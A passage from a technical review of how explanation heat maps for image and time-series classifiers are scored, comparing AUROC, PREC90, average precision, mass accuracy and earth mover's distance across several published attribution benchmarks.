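*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* defends AUROC against the criticism that it reveals too little about the top of a ranking. AUROC uses every item, so chance affects it less than it affects a score based on one threshold. The article's formulas can be used to estimate the difference for an image with 8 important and 56 unimportant pixels. If half of the important pixels pass the PREC90 threshold and the ROC curve has the smooth shape the article treats as typical, sensitivity at that threshold is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.19, and AUROC is 0.78 with a standard error of 0.10. Sensitivity is then 2.2 standard errors above its chance value of 0.09, and AUROC is 2.8 standard errors above its chance value of 0.5.

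AUROC has a modest advantage here, but the calculation assumes that pixels are independent. The article also argues that AUROC, averaged over many datasets, is a better guide to performance at the top of the ranking than scores designed to measure it. It concedes that a single AUROC can mislead when the ROC curve starts flat and rises later, but such shapes tend to disappear in the average.

That argument is weaker for attribution maps. Map 4 has this kind of curve, which stays at the bottom for six unimportant pixels and then rises straight to the top. In a benchmark with fixed suppressors, the same pixels may outscore the signal in many images, so the flat start would remain in the average.

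### Sparse maps and tiny noise

Map 2 gets the highest possible PREC90 only because its zeros are exactly equal. Adding random noise to them would break the ties, even if the noise were as small as a rounding error and far too weak to see in a heat map. The three highlighted pixels would stay on top, but the map would become dense, and the threshold would fall through the other 61 pixels until five unimportant ones had passed it.

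If none of the five remaining important pixels ranks above the sixth unimportant one, PREC90 drops from 1 to 3/8, or 0.375. This happens in 58% of random orders. In another 32%, exactly one of the five ranks above it, and PREC90 is 0.444. PREC90 averages 0.41 over all orders. A single random order can also change AUROC, typically by about 0.08, but the average stays at 0.688 because counting a tie as half gives the same result as averaging over random orders.

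Wilming and colleagues introduced PREC90 to avoid heavily penalising explanations of models that use only some of the important pixels, and the noisy map tests whether it does. If a model uses only three of the eight important pixels because the other five carry the same information, an attribution method that describes the model correctly, with a little noise elsewhere, will produce such a map. On average, the map achieves 58% of the possible improvement over chance in PREC90 and 38% in AUROC. PREC90 is more lenient, as intended, but it still penalises the map for leaving out pixels that the model does not use. A method that sets those pixels to exactly zero avoids the penalty entirely.

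This makes comparisons between sparse and dense maps unreliable. If two programs implement the same attribution method, but one rounds small values to zero and the other keeps them, the first could get a PREC90 of 1 and the second about 0.4 for the same model and input. Their AUROC scores would usually differ much less.

AUROC is this stable only if the software treats ties correctly. If a program orders the zeros in Map 2 by their position in the image, AUROC can range from 0.375, when the five missed pixels come last, to 1, when they come directly after the highlighted ones. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026) documents a mistake of this kind in a related task. The researchers calculated an AUROC for each of 65,536 internal features of an image model to find those that respond to one class of pictures but not another, such as ducks but not rabbits. More than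 99% of the activations were exactly zero. Their sorting routine kept tied values in their original order, so zeros from the class listed first always ranked below zeros from the class listed second.

As a result, 9,848 features appeared to respond more to the second class and only 208 to the first, even though most hardly responded to either. The program gave no warning, and the values looked plausible. Giving tied values their average rank removed the imbalance. The same routine could distort scores for attribution maps, since pixels in the upper left corner usually come early in the list. In the second experiment by Wilming and colleagues, the important pixels are in that corner, so zeros there would tend to rank too low.

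The sparsest possible map has no highlighted features. For one of the networks built by Matuszek and colleagues, four of the seven methods returned an empty map for an example molecule. If every atom scores zero, all pairs are tied, so AUROC is 0.5, as it is for a random order, and PREC90 is undefined.

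## Comparing attribution methods with the two scores

Real attribution methods make several kinds of error at once, so it is hard to predict from invented maps whether AUROC and PREC90 will give conflicting results for these methods. The 2022 benchmark by Wilming and colleagues is the main test of this. Later benchmarks on brain scans changed both the data and the scores.

### The main experiment of 2022

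Wilming and colleagues used five signal strengths (λ₁ = 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08). For each one, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The class pattern and the distractor pattern were the same throughout, while the class labels, the strength of the distractor and the noise varied at random. They used 800 images in each dataset for training and 200 for validation.

Two linear classifiers were trained on each dataset, a logistic regression and a single-layer neural network. Without signal, both were right on about 60% of the training images but only 50% of the validation images, so they had overfitted slightly. At λ₁ = 0.08, their accuracy was almost perfect.

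The attribution methods fall into a few families:

| Method | Score of a pixel |
|---|---|
| Weights, gradient | The pixel's weight in the classifier |
| DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation | Variants of the gradient, identical to it for a linear model |
| Pattern | Covariance of the pixel with the model's output |
| Correlation | The same covariance, divided by both standard deviations |
| FIRM (feature importance ranking measure) | How much the model's expected output varies with the pixel's value |
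| Permutation feature importance (PFI) | Rise in the error rate when the pixel's values are shuffled |
| Empirical model reliance (EMR) | Rise in the loss when the pixel's values are shuffled |
| LIME | Weight in a simple linear model fitted around one image |
| SHAP | Approximate Shapley value, in a version that allows for correlated pixels |
| Anchors | Membership in a small set of pixels that keeps the prediction stable |
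| LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), two variants | Share of the output passed back to the pixel layer by layer |
| Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) | Share of the output, found by approximating each neuron around a reference point |
| PatternNet | Like the gradient, but with patterns estimated from the data in place of weights |
| PatternAttribution | Like DTD, but with reference points estimated from the data |

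Nearly all methods ran with their default settings, so the results show how they perform as most people use them. Some might do better after tuning.

Without a signal, no method's AUROC differed significantly from 0.5. At λ₁ = 0.04 and 0.08, most methods rose above chance, but by very different amounts. The median AUROC of LIME, PFI and EMR soon levelled off at about 0.6, even as the classifiers approached perfect accuracy. Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution had the highest AUROC and PREC90. Correlation came next, with more variation between datasets, and SHAP, DTD and LRP were in the middle.

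PFI, EMR and Anchors did badly on both AUROC and PREC90, but they trailed the other methods by less on PREC90. Otherwise the two scores ranked the methods similarly. Replacing AUROC with average precision gave similar results.

When Wilming and colleagues scored the maps for single images instead of the global maps, PatternNet and PatternAttribution again came first, followed by the gradient. LRP's scores were moderate, and DTD's varied widely.

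Most of the weaker methods scored low because their heat maps highlighted the upper right corner, which contains the distractor but no signal. PFI, EMR and LRP gave this corner much more importance than the lower left corner, where the signal appears without the distractor. Pattern and PatternNet recovered both blobs of the class pattern and left the right half almost empty.

The article also illustrates how unreliable visual judgement can be. For one image at the highest signal strength, the text lists SHAP among the methods that did *not* highlight the right half, but the image's caption lists it among those that did.

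### How much the ranking proves

Theory predicts that Pattern will do well. Let Σ be the covariance of the pixels within one class, which includes the distractor and the noise. If both are Gaussian, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹a, where a is the class pattern. The covariance of the pixels over both classes together is S = Σ + λ₁²aaᵀ if the classes are equally common. Pattern multiplies S by the weights:

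Sw = (Σ + λ₁²aaᵀ)Σ⁻¹a = a · (1 + λ₁²aᵀΣ⁻¹a)

The expression in brackets is a single number, so Pattern returns the class pattern a, up to scale. The mask marks exactly the pixels where a is nonzero, so with enough data Pattern separates the important pixels from the others perfectly. The weights Σ⁻¹a, however, are generally nonzero at suppressors too.

This is a legitimate reason for Pattern to rank first if the data-based definition of importance is the right one. It also means the benchmark could hardly have ranked Pattern low, so the experiment is more informative about the methods that ranked below it. A model-based mask would favour the weights instead.

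The four top-scoring methods are closely related, so their successes are not independent. PatternNet matches Pattern for linear networks, apart from slight deviations in practice, and PatternAttribution builds on the same estimates. For a linear model and Gaussian data, FIRM is Pattern with each pixel's score divided by that pixel's standard deviation.

Like FIRM, Correlation with the model's output divides the covariance by the pixel's standard deviation. It also divides by the standard deviation of the output, but this is the same for all pixels, so the two methods should rank the pixels identically and get the same AUROC and PREC90. Yet FIRM did better. Wilming and colleagues explain Correlation's lower rank by the noise in the upper left corner, which reduces a pixel's correlation but not its covariance. That argument would apply equally to FIRM. A likelier explanation is that the two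 calculations used different targets. The article's formula for Correlation contains the model's output, but its results section describes correlation with the class label.

The results for the sparse methods show what PREC90 added. If a map has only two values, high and zero, and gives the high value to a share t of the important pixels and a share u of the unimportant ones, then

AUROC = ½ + (t − u)/2

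An AUROC of 0.6 means that t − u is 0.2. The map may have flagged a fifth of the important pixels and nothing else, which would be a correct but incomplete explanation, or it may have flagged 60% of the important pixels and 40% of the unimportant ones. The correct but incomplete map has a PREC90 of 1, so a method that produced such maps would have moved to the top of the PREC90 ranking, which PFI, EMR and Anchors did not do. Wilming and colleagues conclude that sparsity only partly explains the poor AUROC of these three methods, and the highlighted upper right corner supports this conclusion.

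Even the smaller gap on PREC90 needs some caution, because it partly reflects how often each method's scores tie. The threshold rule favours ties, and many PFI scores can tie at exactly zero. EMR's maps look just as sparse, but EMR measures a continuous loss, so its low scores are rarely equal and it benefits much less from the rule.

### The second experiment and the imbalance explanation

The second experiment by Wilming and colleagues dropped the lower left blob, so all 8 important pixels lay in the corner that the signal shares with the distractor. For methods that highlight suppressors, PREC90 fell clearly and AUROC fell less. Wilming and colleagues attribute the drop in PREC90 to the greater overlap, and the smaller drop in AUROC to an upward bias under imbalance.

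Imbalance alone cannot have had this effect, because AUROC does not depend on prevalence as such. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with 1, 10 or 50% of the cases positive, and repeated each combination 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUROC stayed constant across the three settings, while the area under its precision-recall curve changed drastically. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) compared many scores on six models and likewise found AUROC mostly flat, with minor fluctuations when positives were extremely rare.

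Imbalance does affect precision. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes it as

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR/r)

where TPR is the sensitivity, FPR the false-positive rate and r the ratio P/N. As r falls, so does precision, even if the map separates the two groups just as well.

PREC90 therefore had a reason to fall that AUROC did not share. To see how much of the reported result this can explain, assume that every blob has eight pixels. The main experiment then has 16 important and 48 unimportant pixels, and at most four unimportant ones may pass the threshold. In the second experiment, five may pass. The table gives the expected scores of some invented dense maps, with pixels in random order within each group:

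| Order of the pixels | AUROC, main | AUROC, second | PREC90, main | PREC90, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All important pixels, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Completely random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Any signal-only blob, then both upper corners mixed, then the rest | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Both upper corners mixed, then the rest | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The third map reproduces the reported result. It belongs to a method that finds the signal wherever it appears alone but cannot distinguish signal from distractor in the upper corners. Its PREC90 drops by a third and its AUROC by only 0.03. No bias is involved, because on average 32 pairs are in the wrong order in each experiment, out of 768 pairs in the main one and 448 in the second.

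Overlap explains some of the drop in PREC90, as Wilming and colleagues say. The share of important pixels that pass the threshold falls from 78% to 67% because the method no longer has an easy blob to find. But the highest possible PREC90 also falls by 0.18, so even a perfect map would score lower without making any more errors.

The last row shows that removing a blob from the mask can raise AUROC. This map displays only the distractor and contains no information about the class. It misses the lower left blob in the main experiment, but the mask in the second experiment no longer includes that blob, so AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.93. PFI, EMR and LRP gave the lower left corner little importance in the main experiment, so dropping it from the mask could have offset part of their AUROC loss from the overlap. The chance-level results at λ₁ = 0 suggest that no method simply displayed the distractor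 regardless of what the model had learned, since the AUROC of such a method would have been well above 0.5.

A weaker version of the imbalance explanation is still defensible. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, gives a simulated example with few positives in which AUROC is 0.95 but average precision is only 0.32. It warns that AUROC does not account for precision in such cases. By contrast, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no reason to call AUROC misleading and argues that the two scores differ because they measure different things.

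The second experiment is compatible with both positions. Confusing the few suppressors with the signal lowers AUROC only slightly, but a user who looks at the brightest part of the map will find that half of it is wrong. Reporting a precision-based score was a good decision because the errors are near the top of the ranking, not because AUROC is distorted.

### Two benchmarks on brain scans

In 2021, Budding and colleagues used data with a far stronger imbalance, with two small artificial lesions in each image of one class and none in the other. One version of the data used slices of real brain scans as backgrounds, and the other used Perlin noise, a smooth random texture, cut to the outline of a brain. The lesions were in the same positions in both versions, so only the background differed. Each version had 42,000 images for training, 6,000 for validation and 12,000 for the final test.

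They trained a convolutional network three times on each background and explained the best one. The average test accuracy was 98.3% on noise and 94.2% on brain scans. They then scored eight attribution methods on 200 images with lesions, using AUROC, mean average precision, and precision at 99% specificity instead of PREC90.

Almost all methods got a high AUROC. Plain gradients also did well on the two precision scores, with both brain scans and noise as backgrounds. One variant of LRP did well on brain scans but less well on noise, while PatternNet did better on noise. Budding and colleagues called AUROC biased because its high values, unlike the precision scores, did not match their impression of the heat maps.

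Visual impressions are weak evidence against AUROC, because a benchmark with a mask is supposed to replace them. The two scores also have different scales. AUROC runs from 0.5 for a random order to 1 for a perfect one. For lesions of about 157 pixels, precision at 99% specificity runs from 0.006 to 0.37 for dense maps under the literal threshold rule, so a good method's precision will look mediocre next to its AUROC.

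The blank area outside the brain may also have raised AUROC. If half of the unimportant pixels were in that area and had the lowest scores in the image, a map with an AUROC of 0.80 inside the brain would get 0.90 for the whole image. Computing AUROC only on the pixels inside the brain would test this.

Gradients, one variant of LRP and PatternAttribution also highlighted lesions in images that had none, mostly on brain scans, and none of the three scores captured this error. An image without lesions has no important pixels, so AUROC and precision cannot measure how serious the error is, and Budding and colleagues could show it only in example maps.

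The results also show that a ranking from one benchmark may not hold on another. PatternNet was among the best methods in the 2022 benchmark, where the signal was in the same place in every image and the model was linear. When the lesions varied in position and the model was a deep network, PatternNet's maps seemed to reproduce much of the background, and the plain gradient did better. The benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell which change mattered most.

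Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) studied the brain lesions again in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*. Like Clark and colleagues in *XAI-TRIS*, they selected as many top-scoring pixels as there were important ones and reported the share of selected pixels that were important, so a perfect map scores 1 whatever the size of the lesions. They did not use AUROC or PREC90.

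PREC90 would have worked badly on these images, which have 270 × 270 pixels, or 72,900. If the lesions in one image covered 200 pixels, the threshold for 90% specificity would select 7,270 unimportant pixels in a dense map, so even a perfect map would score only 0.027. The number of lesions varies from three to five, so the maximum score would also change from image to image.

The scans came from about 1,000 healthy adults. Every image contained lesions, and the task was to tell round ones from irregular ones. Oliveira and colleagues measured roundness as the ratio of a lesion's area to the area of a circle with the same perimeter. Round lesions had a ratio above 0.8, and irregular ones had a ratio below 0.4.

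Oliveira and colleagues tested whether a network's earlier training affects its attribution maps. One version had been trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, and another to tell male from female brain scans. They then retrained each version on the lesions to five depths, from the first block of layers to the whole network, with 15 random starting points per depth. They made attribution maps for the most accurate models and scored only the maps of the 2,371 images that all of these models had classified correctly.

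The networks trained on photographs were more accurate, but their maps were worse for every attribution method when only the first one or two blocks had been retrained. Scores also varied greatly between images, from very good to very poor, even though the models had classified all of these images correctly.

Model accuracy complicates this comparison. An appendix to the preprint *Benchmark data to study the influence of pre-training on explanation performance* (Oliveira, Clark and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations above 0.9 between a model's accuracy and the mean score of its maps for almost every combination of method and earlier training. Each correlation seems to rest on only five points, one per depth of retraining. Accuracy and mean score both tend to rise with depth, so the correlations do not show that higher accuracy itself improves the maps.

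To correct for accuracy, Oliveira and colleagues repeated the analysis with models that all had an accuracy close to 90%. They obtained them mainly by choosing suitable learning rates. These are the mean accuracies of the selected models:

| Retrained part of the network | Trained on photographs first | Trained on brain scans first |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 74.9% | 80.6% |
| Two blocks | 88.7% | 89.8% |
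| Three blocks | 89.4% | 87.8% |
| Four blocks | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| Whole network | 89.3% | 89.4% |

With accuracy matched in this way, the networks trained on brain scans had better maps than those trained on photographs for every attribution method. Their maps scored similarly to those of the most accurate models. The maps of the networks trained on photographs became much worse, although the networks' accuracy had only dropped from near 100% to almost 90%.

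The correction is convincing for the deeper levels of retraining, but it failed for the first block, where no model came near 90% and the two groups still differ by almost six percentage points. It also serves a different purpose from the original comparison. Matching by accuracy helps to isolate the effect of the earlier training, but someone choosing a model to use will normally take the most accurate one and needs to know how good that model's maps are.

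### What a sound comparison reports

The spread of the scores is as important as the average, and it has more than one source. In the 2022 benchmark, each of the 100 datasets yields 200 single-image maps from one trained model. If a method's average AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.05 between datasets, and the AUROC of individual maps has a standard deviation of 0.10 within each dataset, the mean over all 20,000 maps has a standard error of 0.005. Treating the maps as independent would give 0.0008, about six times too small. Averaging within each dataset and then analysing the 100 averages avoids this error.

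The same caution applies to the 2,371 brain images. Oliveira and colleagues drew them from scans of about 200 people, or about a dozen slices per person on average. Slices of the same brain resemble each other, so the uncertainty depends more on the number of people than on the number of slices.

Since all methods explain the same models, a comparison should also be paired. Even when two methods' quartiles overlap widely, one method can score higher on 95 of 100 datasets, which chance cannot plausibly explain. A lead on 60 of 100 datasets is much weaker evidence, since two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

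Readers need P and N to interpret either score, together with PREC90's chance value and ceiling. Raw PREC90 values are not comparable between experiments with different masks. For the 16-pixel and 8-pixel masks above, a dense map that places half of the important pixels above the threshold has a PREC90 of 8/12 (0.67) and 4/9 (0.44), respectively. Rescaling both values so that chance is 0 and the ceiling is 1 narrows the gap but does not close it, giving 0.76 and 0.65. Similarly, Richardson and colleagues found that none of three simple corrections for the chance value removed the effect of imbalance on the area under the precision-recall curve.

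A better correction uses Williams's formula to calculate precision from the sensitivity and false-positive rate measured at the threshold, with the same ratio r in every experiment. With r = 1, the two maps score 0.86 and 0.85, and they differ only because the number of permitted false positives is rounded down. Reporting the sensitivity at the threshold, which is 50% for both maps, is even simpler.

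The report should also include the tie rule and the share of tied scores in each method's maps, because returning exact zeros can raise a method's PREC90. If the evaluation code breaks ties at random, the report should include the number of repetitions averaged over.

A map's score means little without the accuracy of the model it explains. Wilming and colleagues report accuracy at every signal strength, so readers can see that LIME, PFI and EMR stayed near 0.6 even when the classifiers had practically solved the task. Comparisons also need baselines that do not depend on a trained model. Oliveira and colleagues use two edge filters and an untrained network, and Clark and colleagues propose four baselines in *XAI-TRIS*. In the lesion study, some maps from the untrained network gave the lesions more importance than their surroundings, probably because the lesions were brighter.

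## Other scores and when to prefer them

AUROC gives no extra weight to a false positive at the top of the ranking. PREC90 uses a single cut-off, and its maximum and chance values change with the mask. Other scores avoid some of these faults but have others. Average precision, top-k precision, sensitivity at 90% specificity and partial AUROC depend only on the order of the features. Mass accuracy also depends on the sizes of the attributions, and the earth mover's distance depends on both those sizes and the positions of the features.

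### Scores based on the ranking

Average precision (AP) sets the threshold at the score of each important feature in turn and averages the resulting precisions:

AP = (1/P) · Σᵢ precision(sᵢ)

where i runs over the important features. In Map 3 of the five invented maps, which ranks 5 unimportant pixels ahead of the 8 important ones, the precisions run from 1/6 to 8/13, and their mean is 0.440.

Top-k precision is the share of the k highest-scoring features that are important. When k equals P, the number of important features, as in *XAI-TRIS*, top-k precision equals sensitivity, because both divide the number of important features selected by P.

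Sensitivity at 90% specificity uses the same threshold as PREC90 but divides the number of important features that pass by P. Partial AUROC averages sensitivity over all specificities from 90% to 100%, that is,

partial AUROC = (1/0.1) · ∫₀^0.1 sensitivity d(false-positive rate)

For the five maps, the four scores are as follows:

| Map | Average precision | Top-8 precision | Sensitivity at 90% specificity | Partial AUROC |
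|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: perfect order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2: 3 important, then 61 zeros | 0.453 | 0.426 | 0.375 | 0.406 |
| 3: 5 unimportant, then all 8 important | 0.440 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.107 |
| 4: 6 unimportant, then all 8 important | 0.399 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 5: 4 important first, 4 last | 0.552 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Random order, on average | 0.177 | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.058 |

The top-8 precision of Map 2 is an average over random tie-breaks. Unlike PREC90, none of the four scores ranks Map 2 above the perfect map. Three of them also show a smaller drop from Map 3 to Map 4. Average precision falls by 0.04 and partial AUROC by 0.11, whereas sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.

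Wilming and colleagues wanted a score that penalises false positives more than false negatives. A simple test is to move one pixel of the perfect map to the worst possible place:

| Score | Loss if 1 unimportant pixel moves to the top | Loss if 1 important pixel moves to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.018 | 0.125 |
| PREC90 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Average precision | 0.229 | 0.109 |
| Top-8 precision | 0.125 | 0.125 |
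| Sensitivity at 90% specificity | 0 | 0.125 |
| Partial AUROC | 0.179 | 0.125 |

Only average precision and partial AUROC pass this test. For average precision, the two losses are

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(P + 1)) / P  and  (1 − prevalence) / P

so the false positive costs more whenever there are at least three important features. With 64 important pixels among 4,096, it costs nearly four times as much as the miss. For dense maps, average precision therefore comes closer than PREC90 to what PREC90 was meant to do.

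Its main drawback is that it depends on prevalence, so values from different masks are hard to compare. Software packages also differ in how they join the points of the precision-recall curve. The formula above treats the curve as a series of steps. Joining the points with straight lines instead makes little difference for most dense maps, but it raises Map 2's score from 0.453 to 0.727 because a single line then spans all 61 tied pixels. Breaking the ties at random gives 0.528 on average.

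Partial AUROC does not depend directly on prevalence, so it is the better choice when the size of the important region varies. It still needs a cut-off, and an experimenter may prefer 99% to 90% specificity for large images. In scikit-learn, `roc_auc_score` with `max_fpr=0.1` returns a rescaled version in which chance is 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1.

### Sensitivity in place of PREC90

For single dense maps with the same P and N, sensitivity at 90% specificity gives the same ranking as PREC90 if k is at least 1, because TP/P and TP/(TP + k) both rise with TP. Averaging the scores over several maps can make the rankings differ. Suppose one method finds all 8 important pixels in half of its maps and none in the other half, while another always finds 3. The first has the higher mean sensitivity (0.5 against 0.375) but the lower mean PREC90 (0.308 against 0.375). Mean PREC90 is higher for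 the consistent method because each further important pixel adds less to the score than the one before.

Sensitivity is easier to interpret, since a perfect map always scores 1 and the chance value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), close to 0.1 for large images. It also removes the advantage that PREC90 gives to sparse maps. But it penalizes every missed feature in full, which is a disadvantage if the model legitimately ignores some of the important features. False positives also do not lower it until they push important features below the threshold.

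### Mass accuracy

Mass accuracy is the share of the total importance that falls on important features:

mass accuracy = Σᵢ |sᵢ| / Σ_d |s_d|

Here i runs over the important features and d over all features. Mass accuracy depends on the scores themselves, not just their ranks. Map 1 ranks every important pixel above all the others. If its important pixels score 1 and the others 0, its mass accuracy is 1, but if the others score 0.99, it is 0.126, barely above the prevalence of 0.125. For Map 3, the order only implies that the mass accuracy is below 8/13. Map 2 is the only one of the five maps whose order determines its mass accuracy, which is 1 because all its importance lies on three important pixels.

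Because mass accuracy depends on the size of the attribution scores, it can distinguish a clear heat map from a nearly uniform one, which AUROC cannot do. It also changes little under the tiny noise that makes PREC90 unreliable for sparse maps. If the three highlighted pixels in Map 2 score 1 and the 61 zeros become 0.001, mass accuracy drops only from 1 to 0.98.

Mass accuracy also works with very few features. In the three-feature example by Gjølbye and colleagues, the suppressor's gradient is as large as the other two features' gradients combined when the two signals have opposite signs. AUROC is then 0 and PREC90 is undefined, but mass accuracy is ½, which describes the map better than either. Their method, PatternLocal, uses training data from around the input to relate the features to the output of a simple local model. In this example it gives the suppressor a score of zero, so the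 mass accuracy is 1.

The drawback is that mass accuracy depends on the relative sizes of the attribution scores. Multiplying all scores by the same number leaves it unchanged, but squaring them does not. For one important feature with a score of 2 and one unimportant feature with a score of 1, squaring raises mass accuracy from 0.67 to 0.80. Two attribution methods that rank the features identically can therefore get different results because one has more extreme scores.

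Small scores on many unimportant pixels can also lower mass accuracy substantially. If 64 important pixels score 1 and 4,032 unimportant ones score 0.05, mass accuracy is only 0.24, although the object would stand out clearly in a heat map. A map that highlights a single pixel has a mass accuracy of 1 if that pixel is important, so mass accuracy should be reported with a score that penalizes missed important pixels.

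### Earth mover's distance

All the scores so far treat a false positive next to the object like one at the far edge of the image. The earth mover's distance does not. It treats the map as a pile of earth, scales it to the same total as the mask, and finds the cheapest way to move it into the shape of the mask. Moving a unit of importance costs the distance it travels. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues turn this cost into a score:

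EMD score = 1 − (cheapest total cost) / (largest distance between two pixels)

where the total importance is 1. In an 8 × 8 image, the largest distance is 7√2, or 9.9. If the only important pixel is in a corner, a map that highlights only its direct neighbour scores 0.90, and a map that highlights only the opposite corner scores 0. AUROC is the same for both, since in each map one unimportant pixel outranks the important one and the others tie with it.

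This leniency towards near misses is useful when the exact edge of the object is uncertain, or when an attribution method produces blurred maps. But it can be misplaced if the neighbouring pixels are suppressors, because the score then penalises a method only slightly for confusing them with the signal.

The raw score also depends on where the object is. In a large square image, a completely uniform map scores about 0.73 if a small object is in the centre and about 0.46 if it is in a corner. A raw score of 0.7 could therefore be good or worthless, so a comparison needs the score of an uninformative map for each mask. The score also requires meaningful distances between features, which pixels and time points have but the columns of a patient record do not.

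### How the group behind PREC90 changed its scores

Wilming and Haufe, who worked on the 2022 benchmark, wrote *XAI-TRIS* with Clark. The 2022 benchmark used linear problems on 8 × 8 images. *XAI-TRIS* uses 64 × 64 images, adds three nonlinear problems, and replaces AUROC and PREC90 with top-k precision, the earth mover's distance and mass accuracy.

The linear problem has a T or an L at a fixed place. One nonlinear problem varies the figure's position, another depends on both figures at once, and a third multiplies the figure with the background instead of adding it. Each problem comes with backgrounds of independent noise, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs. Smoothing turns pixels near a figure into suppressors, because their noise is correlated with the noise inside the figure.

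Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination of problem and background. They trained a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, but didn't use the linear classifier on the nonlinear problems. They tested sixteen attribution methods.

They wanted scores suited to images with few important features. As in 2022, they did not want to penalise a map for omitting important pixels the model does not use. They concede that top-k precision and the earth mover's distance do not fully meet this standard, and they report top-k precision only in an appendix. They say mass accuracy does meet it, because the score does not depend on which important pixels receive the importance. Mass accuracy also uses the whole map instead of the top few pixels, and directly measures how much importance falls outside the mask.

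Mass accuracy does not change when importance moves from one important pixel to another, but it falls when importance disappears from important pixels while the false positives remain. Suppose eight important pixels score 1 each and the unimportant ones score 2 in total, so mass accuracy is 0.8. If five of the important pixels drop to zero and the other three take over their importance, mass accuracy stays at 0.8. If the other three keep their old scores, it falls to 0.6. Misses leave mass accuracy unchanged only when the map has no false positives or the ratio of correct to false importance stays the same.

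PREC90 would have suited this benchmark poorly anyway, because dense maps could have scored at most 0.59 in the linear problem and 0.14 in the one with moving figures. A perfect map scores 1 on each of the new measures.

The benchmark also includes four baselines that ignore the model. Two are edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, which approximate the first and second derivatives of the brightness, respectively. The other two are a map of random numbers and the image itself. With smoothed noise, the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all attribution methods when the figures moved and when the class depended on both figures. A likely reason is that heavily smoothed noise has few sharp edges, so the outline of a figure stands out.

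Clark and colleagues advise caution about the problem in which the figures move. They had raised the signal strength until the classifiers reached 80% accuracy, which made the figures unusually conspicuous and explains why the filter succeeded. The attribution methods should still have done better, because they had access to a model that solved the task.

No attribution method scored best in every setting. Smoothed noise lowered the scores in most settings, as expected if methods assign importance to suppressors. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem, as they had in 2022, but less well on most of the nonlinear ones. They did best when both figures appeared in every image, because they tend to reproduce the patterns of both classes regardless of the input.

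Gjølbye and colleagues later tested PatternLocal on the same images, again using the earth mover's distance, along with the share of importance outside the mask (1 minus mass accuracy). PatternLocal consistently outperformed the other attribution methods after extensive tuning.

### Normalised precision-recall curves for time series

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, use the area under the precision-recall curve. They hide a pattern such as a pulse or a sine wave at a random position in a noisy series of 150 time points, and the mask marks the time points it covers. Because the length of the pattern varies, they correct the area for chance:

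AUPRC′ = (AUPRC − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence)

A random order then scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Baer and colleagues tested gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the change in the output. In four datasets, the pattern was twice as strong in one class as in the other. In another four, it was twice as long, covering 40% of the series instead of 20%. The class with the stronger or longer pattern had better attribution maps in seven of the eight datasets. They conclude that the attribution methods really work better for some classes than for others.

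This conclusion is well supported for differences in strength, where both classes have the same prevalence. For differences in length, prevalence differs too, so some of the gap could come from the score. Suppose a map for a long series ranks all important time points and a random quarter of the unimportant ones at the top, in random order. Its AUROC is 0.875 whatever the length of the pattern. At a prevalence of 20%, precision in the top group is 0.5 and AUPRC′ is 0.375. At 40%, precision is 0.727 and AUPRC′ is 0.545. The correction makes the two ends of the scale the same at every prevalence, but values between them still depend on prevalence. Reporting AUROC or partial AUROC as well would show how much of the gap remains without this effect.

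Baer and colleagues also compared AUPRC′ with a deletion test, which needs no mask. The test removes time points in order of importance, once from the most important and once from the least, and compares how fast the model's confidence falls. The two scores were only weakly correlated and often differed on which class had the better maps, so neither can replace the other.

### Enlarged masks in brain imaging

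Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, use mass accuracy on about 45,000 real brain scans. To obtain masks without altering the scans, they change the model's prediction target. They take a measure such as the volume of the caudate nucleus and subtract the part that can be predicted from measures of other brain regions. The remainder should depend only on the caudate, so the caudate's outline serves as the mask.

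They enlarge these masks by 2 mm before computing mass accuracy, because voxels (three-dimensional pixels) just outside a region can reveal its shape or volume. They do not enlarge the masks for small lesions in the white matter, which differ from their surroundings mainly in brightness.

To compute a separate false-positive rate, they enlarge the mask by 2 cm and take the 99th percentile of the importance inside it as the threshold. Any importance outside the enlarged mask that exceeds this threshold is a false positive. Because of the wide margin, only importance far from the target counts. The rate is the share of maps with such an error, so it differs from 1 minus specificity, which is the share of unimportant features above a threshold.

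Across eight brain measures, false-positive rates ranged from 8% to 99% for four versions of LRP and from 0% to 22% for SmoothGrad. GradCAM often missed the correct region. For the brightness of the putamen, its standard version never ranked the correct region among the top three, while SmoothGrad did so in 99% of cases. On ordinary photographs, LRP and GradCAM had high mass accuracy and SmoothGrad did less well, so the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the type of image.

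Siegel and colleagues treat importance outside the target region as a failure of the attribution method. To support this, they blanked out the region and its surroundings and found that models could no longer predict most of the measures. For the brightness of the pallidum, the share of variance explained fell from 74% to zero.

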